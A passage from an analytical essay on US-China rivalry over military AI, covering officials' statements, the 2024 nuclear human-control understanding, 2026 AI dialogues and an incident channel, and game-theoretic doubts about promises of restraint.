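Chinese officials describe the United States in much the same terms as American officials describe China. Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* reported that on 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, condemned "the unrestricted application of AI by the military" and warned that a disaster like the one in the film *The Terminator* could happen. A journalist had asked him about American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's published answer, he also opposed using an advantage in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony".

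Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, went further at a conference in Malaysia. He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said that China would never allow any country to dominate the technology, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), which repeats a South China Morning Post report. Gao isn't a government spokesman, so his words deserve much less weight than Jiang's. If Beijing shares his view, it thinks America would most like to race while China holds back, and American promises of restraint won't reassure it much.

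Jiang's statement is partly propaganda, and the PLA wants many of the same tools. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting in June that military AI had become "an irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). But an honest Chinese analyst could find plenty of evidence of American commitment, including the use of AI in two military operations, a defence secretary who says that speed wins, and a request for $54.6 billion. The analyst would have to follow American politics closely to know that Congress was unlikely to provide more than a small part of the money. Americans have a similar problem when they read Xi's speeches but can't see the PLA's budget.

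Some Chinese scholars also study the competition in the same terms as Jervis and Glaser. In a May 2026 paper on Chinese views of AI and nuclear weapons, Yuan cites a 2024 Chinese article on how military AI reshapes the balance between attack and defence. A technology that favours attack gives each side more reason to fear the other's build-up.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This remains the most specific public understanding between the two countries on military AI, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to extend it to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. Neither leader seems to have done so publicly.

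Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" and, when asked which ones, said "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

In September a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyber operation, leaving one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The group's work helps inform official talks.

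Later that month the governments took a small step in this direction. They held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both under a single item. It separately reports that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", without mentioning AI. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs but noted that some experts considered the steps important.

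The broadest claim came the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

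Under the first version, a drone couldn't choose a single target without a person, while under the second it could choose hundreds once a person had ordered the operation. Neither version appeared in any written statement from the talks. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the account contains nothing about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

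Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often say things that don't reach the official accounts. But the promise would change little for either side. Pentagon policy already requires human judgement over the use of force, and PLA Daily has insisted for years that commanders decide. The word "involved" is also loose enough to cover an officer who approves a hundred targets with one click.

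Such promises are weak evidence of restraint. In the game, a government that intends to race gets 3 if the other holds back and only 2 if both race, so it has a reason to promise restraint even if it doesn't mean it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990. A promise is more informative if breaking it would be visible or if keeping it requires a sacrifice.

The incident channel and the crisis memorandum could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, even if both sides keep building as fast as they can. Outsiders may also be able to tell whether they work, because governments tend to say so publicly when the other side ignores them. In February 2023, for example, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.
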